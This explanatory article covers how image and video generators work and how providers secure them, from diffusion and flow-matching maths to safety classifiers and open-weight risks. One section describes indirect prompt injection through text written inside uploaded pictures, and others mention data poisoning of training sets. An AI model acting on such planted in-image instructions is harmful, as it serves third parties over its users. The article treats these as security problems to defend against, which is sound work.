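# Image and video generation models: how they work and how they are secured

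## What these generators do and what has to be protected

An image or video generator is a machine-learning model that makes new pictures or footage on request. The request nearly always contains a prompt, a text instruction such as "a red bicycle against a harbour wall at dusk". It may also contain reference images for the generator to edit, animate or copy from. Some video generators also accept clips and sound recordings.

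The simplest job is text to image, which turns a prompt into a picture. Image editing changes part of an existing picture. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) lists typical edits, such as removing an object, updating the words on a label or clearing up motion blur. A generator can also combine several pictures into one, such as by placing a chair from one photograph in a room from another. Video generators work from a prompt alone or animate a still picture, and many can alter real footage. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* shows a clip edited so that a mirror ripples like liquid when a person touches it. Most new video generators also produce speech, music and background noise.

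### A short history

In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks, a method that trains two networks against each other. One turns random numbers into a picture, the other classifies pictures as real or artificial, and each improves as the other does. The method could produce remarkably realistic faces, but training was unstable and it worked poorly for varied scenes.

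Diffusion replaced the earlier approach. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed the idea in 2015, and Jonathan Ho and colleagues made it produce high-quality pictures in 2020. Engineers add noise to training pictures until nothing recognisable remains, and train a network to remove the noise step by step. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, with the prompt guiding each step. In 2022 Robin Rombach and colleagues published latent diffusion, which runs this process on a latent, a compressed numerical form of the picture, instead of on the pixels. This reduced the computation enough for Stable Diffusion, a latent diffusion model released publicly the same year, to run on home graphics cards. Many current generators belong to the same family. MAI-Image-2.6, for example, learns by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which the network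 predicts the velocity that carries random noise to a finished latent.

Video generators came next. Runway (2025) calls its Gen-1 the first publicly available one, and OpenAI showed its first Sora model in early 2024. During 2025, several companies began to generate video and sound together.

Image generation also moved inside chat models in 2025. OpenAI had relied on DALL·E 3, a separate generator, until March 2025, when it built image generation into its chat model, GPT-4o, so that pictures could draw on whatever that model had learned. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) names reliable lettering inside pictures as one gain and warns that the new abilities bring new risks. A model that both understands and produces text and images is called a unified multimodal model. Google listed image output as experimental in Gemini 2.0 Flash, and by February 2026 it had a dedicated version,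 Gemini 3.1 Flash Image. That model accepts up to a million tokens of text and images at once, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026). A token is one unit of the sequence the model processes, such as a piece of a word or a small patch of a compressed image.

### What people use in late 2026

OpenAI's current image product, ChatGPT Images 2.5, comes in two models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that its main advance is in editing, where a user can change the setting or style of a picture and keep more of the original detail. Google's image models are nicknamed Nano Banana, and the newest, Nano Banana 3, came out on 8 December 2026. Google (2026) says the model takes up to 14 reference images and can split a picture into separate layers for subject, background and text. It is open to all Gemini users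 aged 18 and over, according to *Google launches Nano Banana 3 with precise image editing* (Keverenge, 2026). Microsoft offers MAI-Image-2.6, which dates from August 2026, through its own products and developer services.

Video generators now produce longer clips and accept more inputs. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, released in November 2026, generates and edits 15-second clips at a price 30% lower than before, according to Nangia (2026), in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*. Oberoi (2026), in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, found that the Gemini app required Google's Ultra subscription, but anyone could try some of the model's features for free in Google's Flow and Vids tools. Seedance 2.5, from TikTok's Chinese owner ByteDance, can produce 30 seconds of video with sound from a single request, which can include up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips, according to ByteDance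 Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). Its successor may follow in late December, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026). Sand.ai's MAGI-2, released on 25 November, has the same 30-second limit and accepts up to 20 references. It costs half a yuan per second of high-definition video, a tenth of the price of comparable models, 杨 (2026) reported in *视频生成模型 MAGI-2 正式发布* for the Chinese technology site DoNews.

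OpenAI has been leaving this market. In September 2025 it launched a Sora app that let people put themselves into short videos, and the app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. By January downloads had dropped 45%. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* attributed the closure to a shortage of computing power and a wish to focus on business products. A planned deal in which Disney would have licensed more than 200 characters and invested $1 billion fell through before any money was paid. The app and website closed on 26 April 2026, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September 2026 as the end of the API, which let other companies' software use the model. The closure did little to reduce supply. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that while OpenAI was preparing to close Sora, ByteDance opened Seedance 2.0 to paying users of its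 editing app CapCut in the United States, Japan, Latin America and elsewhere.

Besides these commercial services, there are models with open weights, meaning parameters that anyone can download, run and alter. Martindale's *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* (2026) reports that Qwen-Image-2.1 has only 7 billion parameters and makes a picture in under 30 seconds on an RTX 3090, a graphics card for home computers. gen-ai.news' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) describes a still smaller model, from Black Forest Labs, that also edits pictures and combines several references. Lightricks' LTX-2.5 generates video and can also alter real footage, according to gen-ai.news' *LTX-2.5* (2026). Open models no longer trail far behind commercial ones. A November ranking by blind human votes placed at least one open-weight video model in the top three, according to gen-ai.news'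 *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026).

### The model and the system around it

The model is a large set of numbers and the code that runs them. It has no user accounts or age checks. ChatGPT and Gemini are larger systems, in which the provider's software receives a request, passes it to the model and returns the result. The provider can also run safety classifiers, which are separate models that detect whether a prompt, an input picture or an output breaks the rules. OpenAI, for instance, checks the request, the uploaded pictures and the finished image.

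Providers do not expect the model alone to be safe. Microsoft filters its training data but still assumes that image models can produce harmful content on request, so it also filters prompts and outputs. Its safety evaluation concentrated on the safeguards in its products, and OpenAI limits its findings to the model and safeguard configurations it tested. Neither company's results predict how the model would behave in another company's product without those safeguards.

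A hosted generator is one that people can reach only through its provider's service, so the provider can check every request, suspend an account or withhold a feature. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), for example, describes a model that can change what a person in a video says, an ability Google has restricted while it studies how to offer it safely.

Once someone downloads a model's weights, the developer can no longer enforce these controls or recall the files. Whoever runs the model on a private computer decides which checks to keep. Open weights let researchers examine the model and users keep their pictures at home, but they also make the model easy to alter. *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, an earlier Black Forest Labs model, comes with a recommendation for LoRA training. A LoRA is a small add-on set of weights that teaches a model a new subject or style, such as a particular person's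 face or a company's house style. A licence can forbid some uses, but it works through the law and does not stop the files from running. For example, Nvidia restricted its Nemotron-Labs-Image model to non-commercial research and evaluation when it published the weights in November 2026, according to the Chinese-language report 凤凰网科技's *英伟达开放新生图模型权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026).

### Five things that can go wrong

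The failures differ in who causes them, what that person needs and who suffers.

| Failure | Attacker | Access needed | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden output | A user who wants it; sometimes nobody, when an innocent request misfires | An account with a hosted generator, or open weights | The person in the picture; people who come across it |
| Leakage of training data | Someone looking for copies of training pictures | Many requests to the model, or its weights | People and artists whose work or likeness was in the training data |
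| Corruption of the model | Someone who plants training examples or tampers with weights | A source from which the builder gathers data, or a site that distributes models and add-ons | The builder, later users and anyone the altered output harms |
| Deception by the output | A fraudster, a propagandist, a vindictive acquaintance | Any capable generator | Whoever relies on the picture, including automated systems; anyone it misrepresents |
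| False or missing signs of origin | Someone who removes a mark from a fake or adds one to a real photograph | The finished file and editing software | Viewers; people whose genuine pictures others dismiss |

Providers decide for themselves what to forbid. Google's policy for its Gemini models covers sexual abuse of children, hate speech, harassment, dangerous instructions and sexually explicit material, among other things. For Gemini Omni Flash, Google DeepMind treats deliberate misuse and failure during ordinary use as separate problems, because a filter for hostile prompts won't catch a harmful image that results from an innocent one.

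Leakage depends on memorisation, a model's ability to reproduce particular training images or clips almost exactly. OpenAI trains its image models on material from the public internet, from partners and from users. It filters this material to reduce personal information, but someone who has never opened an account can still appear in it. Training on public material also allows data poisoning, in which an attacker plants training examples that change what the model later produces. The attacker can do this by publishing something the company collects, without breaking into its systems.

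Deception often involves no forbidden content. A generated picture of a dented car door is harmless until someone attaches it to an insurance claim. Pictures can also deceive software, such as programs that check identity documents or process receipts. Provenance metadata (a signed record attached to the file) and watermarks hidden in the pixels or sound should help by showing where a file came from. But a fake may pass for a photograph if its mark is missing, and a genuine photograph may lose its value as proof if someone adds a false mark.

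In most of these cases the victim is someone other than the user. Around the start of 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to sexualise photographs of real women who had not consented. Terms of service bind the customer but give little protection to someone who appears in a customer's upload, and that person may never learn that the generated picture exists.

### What a picture does that a paragraph does not

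Some of these dangers exist with written text too, but realistic pictures make them worse because viewers seem to see the person's own face and body doing the thing, instead of just reading a false claim about it. OpenAI says the greater realism of ChatGPT Images 2.5 could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes of real people, places and events. People also treat photographs and recordings as evidence. Newsrooms, courts and employers ask for footage because they do not want to depend on somebody's account.

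A picture can also carry text, so a filter that reads only the chat would miss instructions drawn on a whiteboard in a generated image. It can also miss words in an uploaded image that the model treats as part of the request. OpenAI tested whether its image models could give dangerous help with biology or computer attacks by having them write their reasoning and a final answer inside an image, then grading the answer. Neither model reached the company's threshold for high capability in either field, but OpenAI applied its biological safeguards to the images as a precaution.

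A twenty-word prompt leaves almost everything about a picture open, including how old a person looks, what they are wearing and how close they stand to someone else. The generator fills in these details. A check on the prompt can reject an obviously bad request early and with little computation, but only a check on the finished picture can detect when an acceptable request has produced an unacceptable result. Video takes more work to check because a 30-second clip at 24 frames a second contains 720 pictures and a soundtrack. The harm may also lie in the movement, which no single frame shows.

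### Two photographs and an embrace

Current video generators accept requests such as a photograph of each of two people and a prompt for a video of them embracing. Seedance 2.5 allows many more than two pictures.

Users with very different aims could send ordinary portraits and the same one-line prompt asking for a hug. One might be a woman who wants to see her late grandfather hold the child he never met. Another might be a man making footage of a colleague he is obsessed with, or a forger who wants to show a minister in the arms of a convicted criminal. A classifier that checks each input separately finds two faces and a request for a hug. If the resulting video is harmful, it is a combined-input failure, a harmful output from inputs that are each harmless alone. Whether it is harmful depends on who the two people are, whether they agreed, how the generator interprets "embracing" and where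 the clip goes afterwards, very little of which can be learned from the files.

Google's Gemini Omni lets users create an avatar, a digital version of themselves that looks and sounds like them, but they must first record themselves speaking a series of numbers, according to eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts*. The recording gives some assurance that the person in the avatar is present and willing. Applied more broadly, the same rule would block the stalker and the forger, because their subjects would have to cooperate. It would also block the woman with the photograph of her grandfather, because he can no longer record anything.

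## Encoding the prompt and the reference pictures

The network that draws a picture works only with numbers. When a user sends two portraits and asks for an embrace, other software must first convert the sentence and the photographs into numbers, and no later step can recover what this conversion loses. In most current generators, a text encoder converts the prompt and an autoencoder converts the pictures. If the user asks to edit an existing picture, it often passes through both.

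### From words to vectors

A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. The text encoder, usually a transformer, then recalculates each vector using the tokens around it, so "bank" gets different numbers in "river bank" and "bank loan". The generator receives these vectors, not the original letters. Developers usually freeze the encoder, keeping its weights fixed while they train the generator.

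The first Stable Diffusion models used the text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their captions. Training moved the vectors of matching pictures and captions closer together and moved those of mismatched pairs further apart. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which relied on CLIP alone, handled single concepts well but failed at complex compositions, according to *oboro* (2025). T5, a Google model that learned from text alone, handles sentence structure better. Its encoder is also much larger. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) gives 4.7 billion parameters for the encoder of T5-XXL and 354 million for a large CLIP encoder. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 used both CLIP and T5.

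Many builders have since switched to vision-language models, which are chat models that accept pictures as well as text. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) lists three reasons for choosing Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL: its training had already aligned language with pictures, it had lost little of its ability with text, and it could take in a source picture, which made editing possible. Qwen-Image puts the user's words inside a fixed template with an instruction to describe colours, quantities, shapes, textures and positions. The generator then uses the vectors from Qwen2.5-VL's last layer.

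A vision-language model in this role normally writes no reply. In Qwen's image editor, as *Analysis-by-Proxy* (2026) describes it, the picture and the instruction pass once through 28 layers, and the resulting vectors go straight to the generator. An encoder that writes nothing can't decline a harmful request by writing a refusal, as a chat model does, so a builder can't assume that the model's safety training still protects anyone. *S1-Omni-Image* (2026), a model for scientific figures, does write out its reasoning and an answer before it draws, and the vectors from all of that text guide the picture.

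### What the newer encoders gain

*GRAN-TED* (2025) attributes the switch to better instruction following and a better understanding of how the parts of a scene fit together. Controlled tests only partly support this explanation. In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained generators that differed only in their encoders. T5Gemma, a newer encoder with the same general design as T5, gave better overall results than the language models and the vision-language models. Its 9-billion-parameter version had no clear advantage over the 2-billion one. These tests covered only text prompts and small pictures of 256 by 256 pixels.

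A team led by a Huawei laboratory in Hong Kong found that a larger encoder did help. In *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), enlarging a frozen language-model encoder from 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters raised the score on GenEval, a test of prompt following, from 0.603 to 0.648. But the generators in this comparison had not finished training, and the Boogu team distrusts GenEval because one of its own configurations scored 0.92 while the stronger model it released scored 0.85. Editing is probably the best reason to use a vision-language encoder, because T5 cannot process pictures.

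How a builder extracts the vectors also affects the results. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* found that using only a language model's last layer gave worse results than using T5. Averaging the normalised outputs of several layers is one remedy, though Qwen-Image performs well with only the last layer.

The encoder may also receive a different prompt from the one the user typed. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate model that expands short requests into detailed ones. According to the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), MOSS-Image uses OpenAI's GPT-6 for this step, and its generator accepts up to 4,096 text tokens. Rewriting usually improves the picture, but it can add details the user didn't request, so Boogu's rewriter is meant to leave clear prompts unchanged. A safety check that covers only the typed prompt will miss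 these additions.

Small changes in wording can also matter. When the Boogu team added the Chinese character for "and" to a request for a paper-cut dragon and phoenix, the picture changed markedly, although the meaning stayed the same. A tester who tries one phrasing of a forbidden request therefore learns little about how the model handles paraphrases of it.

### From pixels to tokens

A colour image of 1024 by 1024 pixels has 3,145,728 values, three per pixel for red, green and blue. An autoencoder uses one network to compress the image into a smaller set of values, called a latent, and a second network to turn the latent back into pixels. Builders train the pair until the reconstruction closely matches the original. Qwen-Image's autoencoder shrinks each side eightfold and stores 16 values, one per channel, at every position of the smaller grid. The latent therefore has 128 × 128 × 16 =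 262,144 values, a twelfth as many as the original image.

Software then cuts this grid into patches of 2 by 2 positions and joins the values of each patch into one token. This produces a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 tokens. Each token has 64 values and covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels. Finally, a learned matrix converts each token to the transformer's width. In FLUX.2 klein 4B, that width is 3,072 numbers, according to *Latent Fusion* (Dulani, 2026).

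Microsoft's *Mage-Flow* (2026) produces the same number of tokens without patches. Its autoencoder shrinks each side of the image sixteenfold and stores 128 channels.

| Generator | Shrinkage per side | Channels | Latent values | Patch | Tokens | Values per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 8 | 16 | 262,144 | 2 × 2 | 4,096 | 64 |
| FLUX.2 | 8 | 32 | 524,288 | 2 × 2 | 4,096 | 128 |
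| Mage-Flow | 16 | 128 | 524,288 | none | 4,096 | 128 |

*Figures for an image of 1024 by 1024 pixels.*

Mage-Flow saves time in the autoencoder, which needs about 1/12 as many operations as the FLUX.2 autoencoder to encode a picture and about 1/22 as many to decode one, with similar accuracy. Fast generators benefit most because decoding takes up a larger share of their time. When FLUX.2 klein makes a picture of this size in four steps, decoding takes 14% of the total time.

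Compression also loses detail. Qwen-Image-2.0 shrinks each side of the image sixteenfold and uses 64 channels, which keeps the total at 262,144 values. Its autoencoder reconstructs ordinary photographs as accurately as its predecessor did, at 33.42 decibels on a standard measure of pixel error where higher is better. On pictures full of text, accuracy fell from 36.63 to 32.81 decibels, which means the squared error is roughly 2.4 times as large. More channels would preserve more detail, but the Qwen team warns that they make latents harder for the generator to learn.

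An image-editing model has the same losses, so the autoencoder slightly changes even the parts of a photograph that a user wants left alone, unless the software pastes the original pixels over them. An autoencoder for video, such as the one in *VINCIE-NExT* (2026), compresses across frames as well as within each frame.

### Two routes for a source picture

Qwen's image editor encodes the source picture twice. A vision-language model processes it together with the instruction, and an autoencoder compresses it into a latent. Suppose a user uploads a family photograph and asks for the older man's jacket to be green. The vision-language model identifies the man and the jacket, while the latent contains details of the cloth's weave, the man's face and the wallpaper behind him.

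*CrossPair* (2026) explains why one route is not enough. The vision-language model tends to lose fine visual detail, while the latent keeps that detail but does not separate the requested change from everything else in the picture. *From Dense Prediction to Visual Editing* (2026) divides the work in the same way, using one set of tokens for what the user wants and another for what the model must copy or preserve.

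The two copies may differ in resolution. Boogu sends its vision-language model a 384 by 384 pixel thumbnail and gives the autoencoder a much larger version. If the original is 1024 pixels on each side, lettering 20 pixels tall shrinks to less than 8 in the thumbnail. The vision-language model may then fail to read a label that the generator copies accurately.

Other models vary this arrangement. Qwen-Image-2.0 runs the prompt and the pictures through its vision-language model together, then discards the picture vectors and puts the pictures' latents in the same sequence as the text. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) doesn't pass the source picture through the vision-language model, so the picture enters only as latents. FLUX.2 klein also uses only latents for reference pictures, because its encoder is a text-only language model. According to *GenPA* (2026), its generator receives text, clean latents of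 the reference images and the noisy latent of the picture being generated.

None of this guarantees a faithful copy. In *DiTailed*, Taioli, Coelho and colleagues (2026) gave open-weight editors product photographs and asked them to isolate a piece of furniture on a white background and rotate it. The editors changed the pattern on a pillow and the shape of one sofa, and they left out rivets and cup holders.

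### Keeping the pictures apart, and what they cost

Most recent image-editing models join the tokens of the source picture to those of the picture they are making. The transformer's attention operation compares every token with every other but does not account for their order, so builders add position codes. The usual kind rotates pairs of numbers inside a token's vector by an angle proportional to the token's position. For two tokens with vectors *q* and *k* at positions *m* and *n*, attention computes *q*ᵀ*R*((*n* − *m*)ω)*k*, where *R* is a rotation and ω sets how fast the angle grows with position. The result depends on the tokens' content and the distance between them.

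A picture token's position code needs a row and a column. Mage-Flow's editor adds a third number for the image the token belongs to. A patch at row 20 and column 31 might have the code (20, 31, 0) in the target and (20, 31, 1) in the source, which marks the two patches as being in the same place in different pictures. A second source picture would get the number 2. MOSS-Image reserves a similar number, although its generator does not yet take reference images. Qwen-Image gives each word the same number for row and column, which places the prompt along the diagonal of the grid and keeps it from sharing a row with the picture.

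The software reads the predicted velocity for flow matching from only the target tokens' outputs, but the source tokens still have to go through every layer. With *k* reference images of the same size as the target, the sequence is *k* + 1 times as long. Attention then takes about (*k* + 1)² times as much computation, and the layers that handle tokens individually take *k* + 1 times as much.

| Reference images | Picture tokens | Attention cost | Cost of other layers |
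|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,096 | 1× | 1× |
| 1 | 8,192 | 4× | 2× |
| 2 | 12,288 | 9× | 3× |
| 14 | 61,440 | 225× | 15× |

*Prompt tokens would add a little to each row.*

Two portraits thus increase the computation needed for attention about ninefold. Some generators accept up to fourteen references, which would take far more computation at full size, so builders have a reason to shrink them first. *WeAgent-MMGenEdit* (2026) sets a separate resolution for each reference, so a wide banner and a small portrait need not share one format. The user's wait grows more slowly than the table suggests. On one Nvidia A100 processor, Mage-Flow's base model took 6.5 seconds to generate a picture in 30 steps, and its editing version took 10.6 seconds.

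A builder can avoid the longer sequence by stacking the source on the target. Each target token then also carries the values of the source patch at the same position, so the number of tokens stays at 4,096. In early experiments for FLUX.1 Kontext, a large editor with plenty of training data, Black Forest Labs found that stacking worked less well than joining. Dulani tried both methods on 1,398 professional photo edits and found that stacking kept everything in place, while joining let objects drift. But Dulani trained each version only once, and the stacked model had mostly learned to adjust the look of the whole picture instead of making selective changes. Stacking also needs a source that lines up with the target, so it doesn't suit a task like placing the people from two portraits in a new scene.

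Stacking a guide on the latent suits masks well, since a mask marks the region of a picture that should change. FLUX.1 Fill stacks the mask on the latent, along with a copy of the picture with that region blanked out. Other generators treat such guides as ordinary reference images. *Omni-RS* (2026), a model for satellite and aerial images, takes colour maps that show where things should go, and Mage-Flow's editor can turn a sketch into a finished picture.

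### Commands inside pictures

Joining everything in one sequence creates a security problem that chat models also have. In a chat model, the user's messages define the task, while documents and web pages should only supply data. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) describes prompt injection as exploiting the weak boundary between the two. In an indirect attack, a third party plants instructions in material that the model processes later.

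An image editor takes the same two kinds of input: the prompt is the instruction, and the source picture is the material to edit. Encoding turns both into token vectors in one sequence, where attention lets any token influence any other. Position codes record which picture a token came from and where it was in that picture, but not whether the model should follow it as an instruction.

An editing model can change what the source tokens represent as it processes them. Taioli and colleagues decoded the outputs at the source positions, which the software normally discards. In FLUX models these outputs still showed the source picture, but in Qwen-based editors they showed a prediction of the finished picture, even when the target was almost pure noise.

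A strict rule that pictures are only source material, never instructions, would remove features that people want. A decorator may write notes on a photograph of a living room about what to change and expect the editor to follow them. In *CrossPair*, the user demonstrates an edit with a pair of before and after pictures, so most of the instruction consists of pictures. But if a photograph of a shop door includes a notice asking customers to use the other entrance, the editor should preserve the words. The pixels alone do not always show whether a picture's contents are meant as instructions.

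*In-Video Instructions* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2025) showed that video generators, including Google's Veo 3.1, act on commands written in an input picture. The user may not have written those commands. Someone who edits a downloaded poster or screenshot passes its text to the model, perhaps without having read it.

Developers of chat models have tried marking untrusted text, separating instructions from data in a structured query, and training models to prioritize some instructions over others. These methods can reduce the problem, but an image editor also has to handle lettering that reaches it as a latent. LLaDA-Image keeps the source picture out of the vision-language model, but the generator still receives the lettering through the latent.

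Feeding the prompt in through separate attention layers would keep its words separate from the picture, but generators built this way can be worse at rendering long text. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, one scored 0.211 on that task, compared with 0.439 for a generator that joined words and picture in a single sequence. Separate layers also wouldn't stop the model from interpreting words inside the picture. For now, anyone who runs an image editor should treat legible text in an uploaded picture as possibly part of the request.

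## Generating the image

After encoding the prompt and any reference pictures, most current generators start from a latent of pure noise and change all its numbers together over a series of steps. At each step, a network called a diffusion transformer predicts how the numbers should change. Developers usually train this network by flow matching.

### Learning a velocity

Let *z* be the latent of a training picture and ε a set of random numbers of the same size, each from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Flow matching joins the two with a straight line:

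*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*)ε + *tz*

The time *t* runs from 0 to 1. At *t* = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at *t* = 1 it is the finished latent. The velocity along this line is the derivative with respect to *t*, which is simply the data minus the noise:

d*x*ₜ/d*t* = *z* − ε

Holderrieth and Erives (2026), in *An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models*, set out the training loop. The software picks a picture and its caption, a random time and some random noise, and mixes the picture with the noise. The network receives the mixture, the time and the caption's vectors *c*, and predicts a velocity *v*. The loss is the squared error:

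*L* = ‖*v*(*x*ₜ, *t*, *c*) − (*z* − ε)‖²

The software adjusts the weights to reduce this loss and repeats the process with another picture. Training never requires a complete run from noise to picture, so each update takes little compute. Many papers, including *Mage-Flow*, count time the other way, with 0 for the picture and 1 for the noise.

The loss can't reach zero, because many pairs of picture and noise produce the same mixture and the network receives only the mixture. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average velocity over all those pairs, weighted by how probable each pair is. Holderrieth and Erives prove that if random noise follows this average velocity from *t* = 0 to *t* = 1, the results have the same distribution as the training data.

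A little algebra makes the average easier to interpret. Solving the first equation for ε and substituting it into the second gives *z* − ε = (*z* − *x*)/(1 − *t*). Averaging over all the pictures that could have produced *x* then gives

*v*(*x*, *t*) = (*m* − *x*)/(1 − *t*)

where *m* is the average of those pictures. The velocity is therefore the distance to the current best estimate of the finished latent, divided by the time left.

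To generate a picture, the software starts with fresh noise *x*. It computes the velocity *v* and takes a small step of size *h*, so that *x* becomes *x* + *hv*, and repeats this until *t* reaches 1. This is Euler's method. Heun's method computes a second velocity at the end of each step and uses the average of the two, which improves accuracy but doubles the computation.

### A picture made of one number

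An example with a single number shows why one step isn't enough. Suppose half the training pictures are −1 (black) and half are +1 (white). A mixture *x* at time *t* could have come from either. Comparing the two normal distributions shows that white is exp(2*tx*/(1 − *t*)²) times as probable as black, which makes the best estimate *m* = tanh(*tx*/(1 − *t*)²). The ideal velocity is then

*v*(*x*, *t*) = (tanh(*tx*/(1 − *t*)²) − *x*)/(1 − *t*)

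Start from *x* = 0.5. At *t* = 0 the best estimate is 0 and the velocity is −0.5, so one full step lands at 0, a grey that appears nowhere in the training data. Every other starting value lands there too. Four steps of 0.25 give a different result:

| Time | *x* | Best estimate of the result | Velocity | *x* after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.000 | −0.500 | 0.375 |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.165 | −0.280 | 0.305 |
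| 0.5 | 0.305 | 0.544 | 0.478 | 0.425 |
| 0.75 | 0.425 | 1.000 | 2.301 | 1.000 |

At first *x* moves towards the grey average, because pure noise contains no information about which picture to make. By the middle of the run, its slight lean towards white is evidence for white, and the later steps amplify it. A start at −0.5 would follow the mirror-image path and end at −1. With real pictures, a single full step would produce a blur, the average of everything that fits the prompt.

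The path in the table bends even though the training lines were straight. *Optimal Transport Flow Matching by Design* (2026) explains that lines between random pairs of noise and data cross. Where they cross, the network can only learn an average of the conflicting directions, so its paths curve. Large steps cut across the curves and miss the end point.

### The link to noise-predicting diffusion

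Many earlier diffusion models predict the noise ε instead of the velocity. On the straight path, either can be computed from the other, since *v* = (*x* − ε)/*t*. *Diffusion Models and Gaussian Flow Matching* (Gao, Hoogeboom and colleagues, 2025) shows that diffusion and flow matching are equivalent when the starting noise is normally distributed. They differ in how quickly the image replaces the noise and in how heavily the loss weights each noise level.

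These choices still matter in practice. For example, dividing by *t* magnifies any error in the predicted noise when *t* is close to 0, and predicting velocity avoids this. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, describes an experiment in which researchers trained the same network both ways. The flow-matching version produced better pictures and needed fewer network evaluations. Because the two families share the same mathematics, researchers can often transfer a sampling method, an attack or a defence from one to the other.

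### Cutting the number of steps

Every step runs the whole transformer, so the number of steps largely determines how much computation an image takes. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports that the company's products and developer services generate more than 3 billion images a week. OpenAI does not publish the computation used for each one, but *Mage-Flow* provides figures for a rough estimate. Its standard model takes 4.37 seconds to generate an image in 20 steps on an Nvidia A100 processor. At that speed, generating 3 billion images a week would keep about 21,700 processors running continuously. The four-step version takes 0.59 seconds and would need about 2,900.

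Distillation makes the shorter run possible by training a student model to reproduce in a few steps what a teacher model does in many. In the example above, a one-step student would have to send 0.5 to +1 and −0.5 to −1. Ordinary flow matching cannot train it to do this, because it pairs each piece of noise with a random picture and the average of those pictures is grey, so the student needs information that only the trained teacher can provide.

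One approach records where the teacher's paths start and end, and trains the student to jump between those points. Another compares the student's pictures as a group with the teacher's. Microsoft's Mage-Flow uses the second approach. The training software adds noise to a picture from the student and gets two predictions for it, one from the frozen teacher and one from a network that keeps learning what the student currently produces. The difference between them indicates how the student's output should change. A discriminator, a network trained to tell real pictures from generated ones, also guides the student. Without the discriminator, the four-step model's score for long English text fell from 0.911 to 0.882.

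The time fell more than sevenfold, from 4.37 to 0.59 seconds, although the number of steps fell only fivefold. Each step probably took less time because the student no longer needed a second prediction for guidance.

Dao and Metaxas (2026) note in *Multi-Patch Global-to-Local Transformer Architecture For Efficient Flow Matching and Diffusion Model* that recent distilled models can produce pictures about as good as their teachers' pictures. A distilled model has different weights from its teacher, so a builder should repeat the safety tests on it.

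### Guidance

In principle, a network trained on captioned pictures needs only the prompt's vectors to draw what the prompt describes. In practice the results often match the prompt poorly, partly because so many captions from the web are wrong. Guidance strengthens the prompt's influence by exaggerating the difference between predictions made with it and without it:

*v*(guided) = *v*(no prompt) + *w* × [*v*(prompt) − *v*(no prompt)]

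With *w* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary prediction, and larger values go beyond it. One network can predict both with and without the caption if the builder deletes the caption from a random share of training examples. Holderrieth and Erives say that almost every AI-generated image or video relies heavily on guidance, with *w* at 4 or more. They call guidance a heuristic because the results no longer follow the distribution of the training data.

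Guidance doubles the number of predictions at each step. Mage-Flow processes both predictions in one batch, which cut the time for a 20-step run from 5.01 seconds to 4.37.

If the prompt in the one-number example asks for white, the best estimate with the prompt is always +1, while the estimate without it starts at 0. At *w* = 3 the guided estimate is 0 + 3 × (1 − 0) = 3, three times as bright as anything in the training data. Starting from 0.5, four steps give 1.125, 1.442, 1.227 and 1. The last steps can undo the overshoot because this example has only one possible white, but real pictures vary along many dimensions, and part of the distortion remains.

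*Classifier-Free Guidance in Flow Matching* (Peng and Ma, 2026) measured this on artificial data with eight clusters arranged in a circle. The condition allowed three neighbouring clusters, each of which should have received a third of the samples. With *w* = 3, the middle cluster received 69% and the outer two about 16% each. In another test, the correct shares were 68% and 32%, and guidance changed them to 83% and 17%. So if a prompt leaves a detail open, guidance can make the most common version even more common.

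The same thing happened with photographs. Peng and Ma generated 50,000 pictures from category labels at each setting. Raising *w* from 1.5 to 2.5 increased precision, the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones, from 0.80 to 0.89, but it lowered recall, the share of the variety in real pictures that the generator covers, from 0.59 to 0.45.

They also tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 5,000 ordinary captions, with only ten network evaluations per picture:

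| Guidance scale *w* | Match with the prompt (CLIP) | Predicted human preference (ImageReward) | Distance from real photographs (FID; lower is better) | Colour saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.317 | 0.648 | 26.9 | 0.301 |
| 5 | 0.319 | 0.710 | 29.2 | 0.407 |
| 7 | 0.315 | 0.433 | 31.4 | 0.492 |
| 9 | 0.305 | −0.030 | 40.8 | 0.555 |

Stronger guidance improved the match with the prompt only up to a scale of about 5. Beyond that, the match worsened and the colours became garish. To fix this, Peng and Ma limit how far guidance can move the estimated result at each step. At a scale of 9, this restored the preference score to 0.826 and reduced the distance from real photographs to 25.6.

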